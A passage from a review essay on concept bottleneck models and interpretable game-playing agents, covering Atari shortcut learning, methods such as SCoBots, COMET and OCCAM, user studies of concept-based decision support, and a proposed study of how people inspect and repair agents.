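### When a fixed vocabulary is cheap

An agent loses least from fixed concepts when people have defined the task in terms of them. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models to check pictures of completed Sudoku boards, which are valid if each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. The bottleneck used those 27 conditions as its concepts. The models had to be right 99% of the time on the boards they judged and could leave the others to a person. The bottleneck handled 80% of the boards, and the ordinary network handled 3%. The named concepts were an advantage because the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule from 1,000 boards.

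Many Atari games suit predefined concepts nearly as well, because the positions and movements of a few objects determine the best action. This helps explain why SCoBots matched ordinary agents in most of the games tested.

An agent with fixed concepts is likely to lose a lot when it meets things its designers didn't foresee, when a rare situation calls for a different action, or when an expert machine uses ideas that people have no words for. Adding discovered concepts can reduce the loss, and Steerling-8B's design seems to lose little accuracy as models grow. But discovered concepts can also be too coarse. Pravetz's Breakout agent had the ghost problem too, because it grouped frames that needed opposite moves.

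### Comparing agents at equal readability

Most of these comparisons set a readable agent against an unrestricted network, so they can't separate what the agent loses by having a bottleneck from what it loses by having its concepts fixed in advance. A fair test would compare human-defined and discovered concepts in agents that are equally easy to read.

Image classification already has tests that come close to this. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, compared models that used the same number of concepts per decision. Their M-CBM, which discovers concepts before naming them, was consistently more accurate than models that used a list of concepts written in advance. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that adds discovered concepts one at a time, choosing each to explain the model's current mistakes. On six image and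 two text data sets, the method needed fewer concepts than other methods that use no human labels, and its accuracy stayed close to that of an unrestricted network. These results suggest that fixing the list in advance lowers accuracy on images, even when the number of concepts is the same.

Counting concepts isn't enough to measure an agent's readability, however, because ten clear concepts are easier to read than ten obscure ones. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring readability by the time and memory needed to compute an action. This allows tests without human volunteers, but it also ignores whether the concepts are clear. Pravetz's 64-row Go policy would score very well, although nobody knows what its concepts mean.

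A better test for agents would show people the concept values and the rule for choosing an action, then ask them to predict the next move and point out any wrong values. Researchers could train agents with named concepts, discovered concepts and both, using lists of different lengths and the same amount of human work on labelling or naming. They would then compare the rewards of agents that people understood equally well on this test. If the agents with discovered concepts earned more, the difference would be the reward lost by fixing the concepts in advance. Any remaining gap to an unrestricted network would be the reward lost by making the agent readable. The games should include some where the named list is known to be incomplete, such as Ms. Pac-Man, because a test on Pong alone would make it look as if fixing the concepts loses no reward.

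## Whether inspection helps people and corrects agents

Someone who can predict an agent's next move may still fail to notice when that move is a mistake. Koh and colleagues measured the benefit of correcting concepts by having a program copy in the true values. A real user has to notice the wrong value first, and may not check for one.

### Emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this question in two experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected the emails to be familiar but their concepts ("time pressure", "operational tone") to be debatable, and the sparrows to be unfamiliar but their concepts ("striped chest", "white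 throat") to be easier to see.

Each participant classified ten items with one of four levels of support:

- no support;
- the model's answer;
- the answer and six concepts, shown in blue if the model had detected them and in grey if not;
- the same display, but with concepts that the participant could switch on or off to see whether the answer changed.

The model was right about eight of the ten items, so anyone who always copied it would score 80%. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

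| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. On the sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. The answer-only group did not do significantly better than unaided people. A bottleneck's support clearly helped, but it is much less clear that showing the concepts helped more than showing the answer alone. Even the best groups scored only three points more than they would have by copying the model.

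Concepts should help people most when the model is wrong. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). This result did not replicate in the sparrow experiment, where people with adjustable concepts still accepted about 40% of the model's wrong answers.

The sparrow groups may also have differed because of who was excluded. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. To even out the groups, they did not assign the last 151 recruits fully at random. They report the same results for the first 400.

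### People who never used the controls

About a third of the people who could adjust concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email experiment and 30 of 86 in the sparrow experiment). When the researchers excluded these people, accuracy with adjustable concepts rose to 86% on the sparrows, compared with 79% for the answer-only group, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). On the emails, there was still no significant advantage after excluding them.

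This comparison has a self-selection problem. People who explore the controls are probably more motivated than people who ignore them. The answer-only group has unmotivated members too, but nobody can identify them, so they stay in the comparison. Suppose the controls had no effect and each group were two thirds careful people, who score 86%, and one third careless people, who score 77%. Both groups would average 83%. Removing the careless people from one group would raise its average by three points.

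Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the gain. When people who ignored the adjustable concepts were excluded, the group's odds of a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people on the emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times on the sparrows. The researchers doubt that self-selection explains the whole gain because the exclusion did not help comparably on the emails, although it did help there. A fairer test would give the answer-only group another optional control and exclude the people who ignored it.

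The people who did use the controls mostly used them on concept values that were wrong. Across all participants, people changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones on the sparrows, and 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones on the emails. Accuracy was 88% on sparrow photographs where someone changed a value and 79% on the others, but there was no such difference on emails.

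Two thirds of the wrong sparrow values therefore stayed wrong, which left the model much less accurate than it could have been. With all six values set to the data set's labels, the same model identified all 59 of its test sparrows.

The researchers had changed some concept names to make them easier to understand, but this may have made checking harder. The encoder had learned "brown crown" from its labels, but participants saw this concept as "crested head", with a definition describing a tuft of feathers. Anyone who looked for a crest was checking for something the model had never learned to detect. Another concept was trained on the colour of the nape but shown as the colour of the eyebrow.

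Trust in the model hardly differed between the groups. When people who never used the controls were excluded, one of eight questionnaire items showed a difference. People with adjustable concepts agreed less that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median was 3.5 versus 4 for the emails and 4 versus 5 for the sparrows. Slightly lower trust may be appropriate for a model that is wrong a fifth of the time.

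Wrong concepts can also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who saw fixed concepts became less likely to accept a correct answer as the number of wrong concepts rose, but people who could change the concepts did not.

### Blackjack, skin images and learning to play

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some players had a model that was right 99% of the time, and others had one that was right 81%.

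Seeing the concepts helped players choose the recommended move. With the better model, players who saw the concepts chose it 91% of the time, compared with 85% for players who saw only the advice. With the weaker model, the figures were 81% and 78%. The combined gain was just significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test for improvement).

Half of the players could also change concept values with sliders, and 23 of those 52 used them. They did not choose significantly better moves overall. Slider users did better than non-users with the weaker model (84% against 76%) but slightly worse with the better model (84% against 87%). These figures have the same self-selection problem and come from groups of only 13 people.

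Slider users also agreed with the model more often, and Furby and colleagues see a risk of misplaced trust. They counted agreement even when the model gave its advice after a player had changed its concepts. A player could therefore replace a correct value with a wrong one, receive worse advice and follow it.

In a second experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged ten skin images each. Their changes mostly made the model's concept values more accurate but generally did not improve its diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts' corrections will work as well as automatic ones.

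In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) studied games with many successive decisions. Participants played three scored games, watched a trained agent with or without explanations, and then played three more. In Connect Four, an explanation might be that a move takes the centre and makes three in a row. Among the 75 Connect Four players, those given such explanations improved significantly more than those given none, the moves alone, or numbers showing each move's value.

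In Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, plain concept explanations did not help the 105 participants. The agent acts so often that even accurate explanations came too fast to be useful and kept repeating the same reasons. Participants improved significantly only when the explanations left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated actions into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

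Unlike the grandmaster study, this one had comparison groups, though each had only 15 people. It measured how well people learned to play, not how well they understood the agent. A separate network chose the explanations by matching them to the agent's situations and moves. In Connect Four, it chose the wrong explanation about 14% of the time, yet players improved about as much as with correct explanations. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, better human performance does not show that an explanation is faithful.

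### Agents on easier games

Named concepts might also make the agents themselves less dependent on shortcuts. In their tests on modified Atari games, Blüml and colleagues trained agents only on the original games and measured how much of their advantage over random play they kept:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

Here, M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and modified games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. When the opponent stood still, the Pong agents' score fell from 19 to −15, a change of about (6 − 40)/40 = −85% if random play scores −21 in both versions.

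SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall. To check that the modified games were no harder, the researchers had 128 people play 15 of them (the results section gives the number as 134). Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and modified versions for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the modified version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the modification added police cars, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine of the same 15 games and more in the other six.

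The comparison exaggerates the typical gap between people and agents, because the researchers picked modifications that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle. People, unlike the agents, could also keep learning while they played the modified game. Some failures are still striking. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the score of a deep agent trained with PPO fell from 31 to about 8 when all the cars stopped moving.

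Some of the SCoBots' advantage comes from not receiving information such as colour. Changing the player's colour in Boxing cut the PPO agent's score from 99 to −1. Such a change doesn't affect an agent that reads positions from the game's memory, but it might affect a learned object extractor. Changes to how the game works still hurt the performance of all the agents that started from a list of objects.

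A small relative loss also doesn't mean that an agent plays well. IMPALA agents, whose steps nobody can read, lost more than half of their advantage in 10 of the 15 games, but their average across the larger set of modified games stayed above the reference score for expert human players.

### Why naming two objects does not separate them

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, point out that describing a game as a list of objects leaves the correlations between those objects intact. Let b be the ball's height in Pong and e the opponent's, and suppose an agent moves its paddle to the height

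w × b + (1 − w) × e.

If e always equals b, the result is b for every value of w, so training does not favor w = 1, the value at which the agent follows the ball. Naming the two heights gives them separate places on the list, but it doesn't add any situations in which they differ.

If the ball is at 100 and the opponent is at 99, an agent with w = 0 moves to 99 and returns the ball. If the opponent stands still at 40, the same agent moves to 40 and misses. The names become useful when a person reads them, decides the opponent shouldn't matter and removes it, as Delfosse and colleagues did.

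### COMET looks for causes

To find out which quantities control which others, Dillies and colleagues built COMET, a program that works out a game's rules from its memory:

1. It records a game together with the contents of memory at every step.
2. It searches for short formulas that link memory to the objects on the screen. For example, the ball's height might be the number in one memory cell minus 14.
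3. It searches for formulas that predict how each of these cells changes, such as adding the number in another cell at every step. It then examines that second cell in the same way, until no new ones appear.
4. A language model labels the cells, for example by recognising that the second one holds the ball's vertical speed.

A causal model of Pong should show that the ball's movement controls the movement of the opponent's paddle. An agent could then recognize that the paddle's height depends on the ball's and may stop matching it if the opponent behaves differently.

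COMET recovered the ball's speed correctly, but the same correlation that misled the agents led it to infer that the opponent moves at the ball's speed. In fact, the opponent moves up or down depending on where the ball is. That rule is more complicated and gives nearly the same result in ordinary play, so the search selected the simpler formula. The researchers propose a behavioural test of the game itself, in which the program would change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes directly.

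COMET describes a game, but the researchers have not yet trained an agent on its output. Like SCoBots, it needs access to the game's memory.

### OCCAM hides the background

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler remedy, called OCCAM, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. It draws a box around each object in the image and blacks out everything else. An ordinary deep network then learns from the masked images, without a list of objects or relations. In some versions, OCCAM also replaces each object with a plain box.

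The researchers trained agents on ordinary Pong and then changed the opponent. The table gives their typical scores, where 21 is the maximum.

| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 21 | −4 | not reported |
| Objects on a black background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Plain white boxes | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8 | 21 |
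| A separate layer for each type | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −21 |

The agent that received a list of objects lost every point when the opponent stood still. Its action selector was an unpruned neural network, so it could use the opponent's position. All the masked agents did much better, although results for some versions varied widely between games.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues conclude that agents don't need symbolic concepts to avoid the Pong shortcut, contrary to a claim they attribute to Delfosse and colleagues. The table is convincing on this point, since it shows that agents can avoid the shortcut without named objects and can still take it when they have them.

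Their explanation is less certain. They suggest that masking, together with the network's tendency to combine nearby parts of an image, leads the agent to use the ball because it touches the paddle. But the agent with ordinary images had the same kind of network, and Pong has little background to remove.

The benefit also doesn't carry over to every game. In the tests by Blüml and colleagues, agents with masked images scored 33 in ordinary Freeway but 0 when the cars stopped, worse than the agent with ordinary images. OCCAM also still relied partly on named objects, because the boxes in these experiments came from OCAtari, the same program that supplies SCoBots with their objects.

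OCCAM therefore weakens the claim that agents need named concepts to be robust, but it doesn't replace named concepts for inspection. Someone inspecting a masked agent couldn't tell whether it followed the ball or the opponent without modifying the game.

### The missing study of agent oversight

The user studies cover single classifications, advice on a player's own moves, and learning from an agent. In none of them does a person supervise an agent and decide whether it is fit for use. Such a study could use the same Atari games:

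1. Researchers train many agents that score equally well in the original games. Some rely on a shortcut that modified games have confirmed, some have a mislabelled concept, and some are sound.
2. They randomly assign people to receive recordings of the agent playing, or the same recordings with a set of ready-made tests, named concepts or discovered concepts. Everyone has the same amount of time.
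3. Each person approves or rejects several agents, says what is wrong with the rejected ones and proposes a repair.
4. The researchers carry out the repairs and test the agents on modifications that the participants never saw.

The results should include everyone assigned to a group, even people who never open the concept display. They should also include how many faultless agents people reject, since a display that only makes people more suspicious would also lead them to catch more faults.

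In a second part, people could step in while an agent acts. Participants in the sparrow experiment could study each photograph, but an Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame chooses about 15 actions a second. Nobody can check six concepts at that speed, so overseers would probably need an alarm that pauses the agent when a concept value looks wrong.

The group with ready-made tests would be the most informative comparison. If its members caught as many faults and repaired them as well as the people who saw concepts, there would be little reason to accept the drawbacks of a bottleneck for this purpose.
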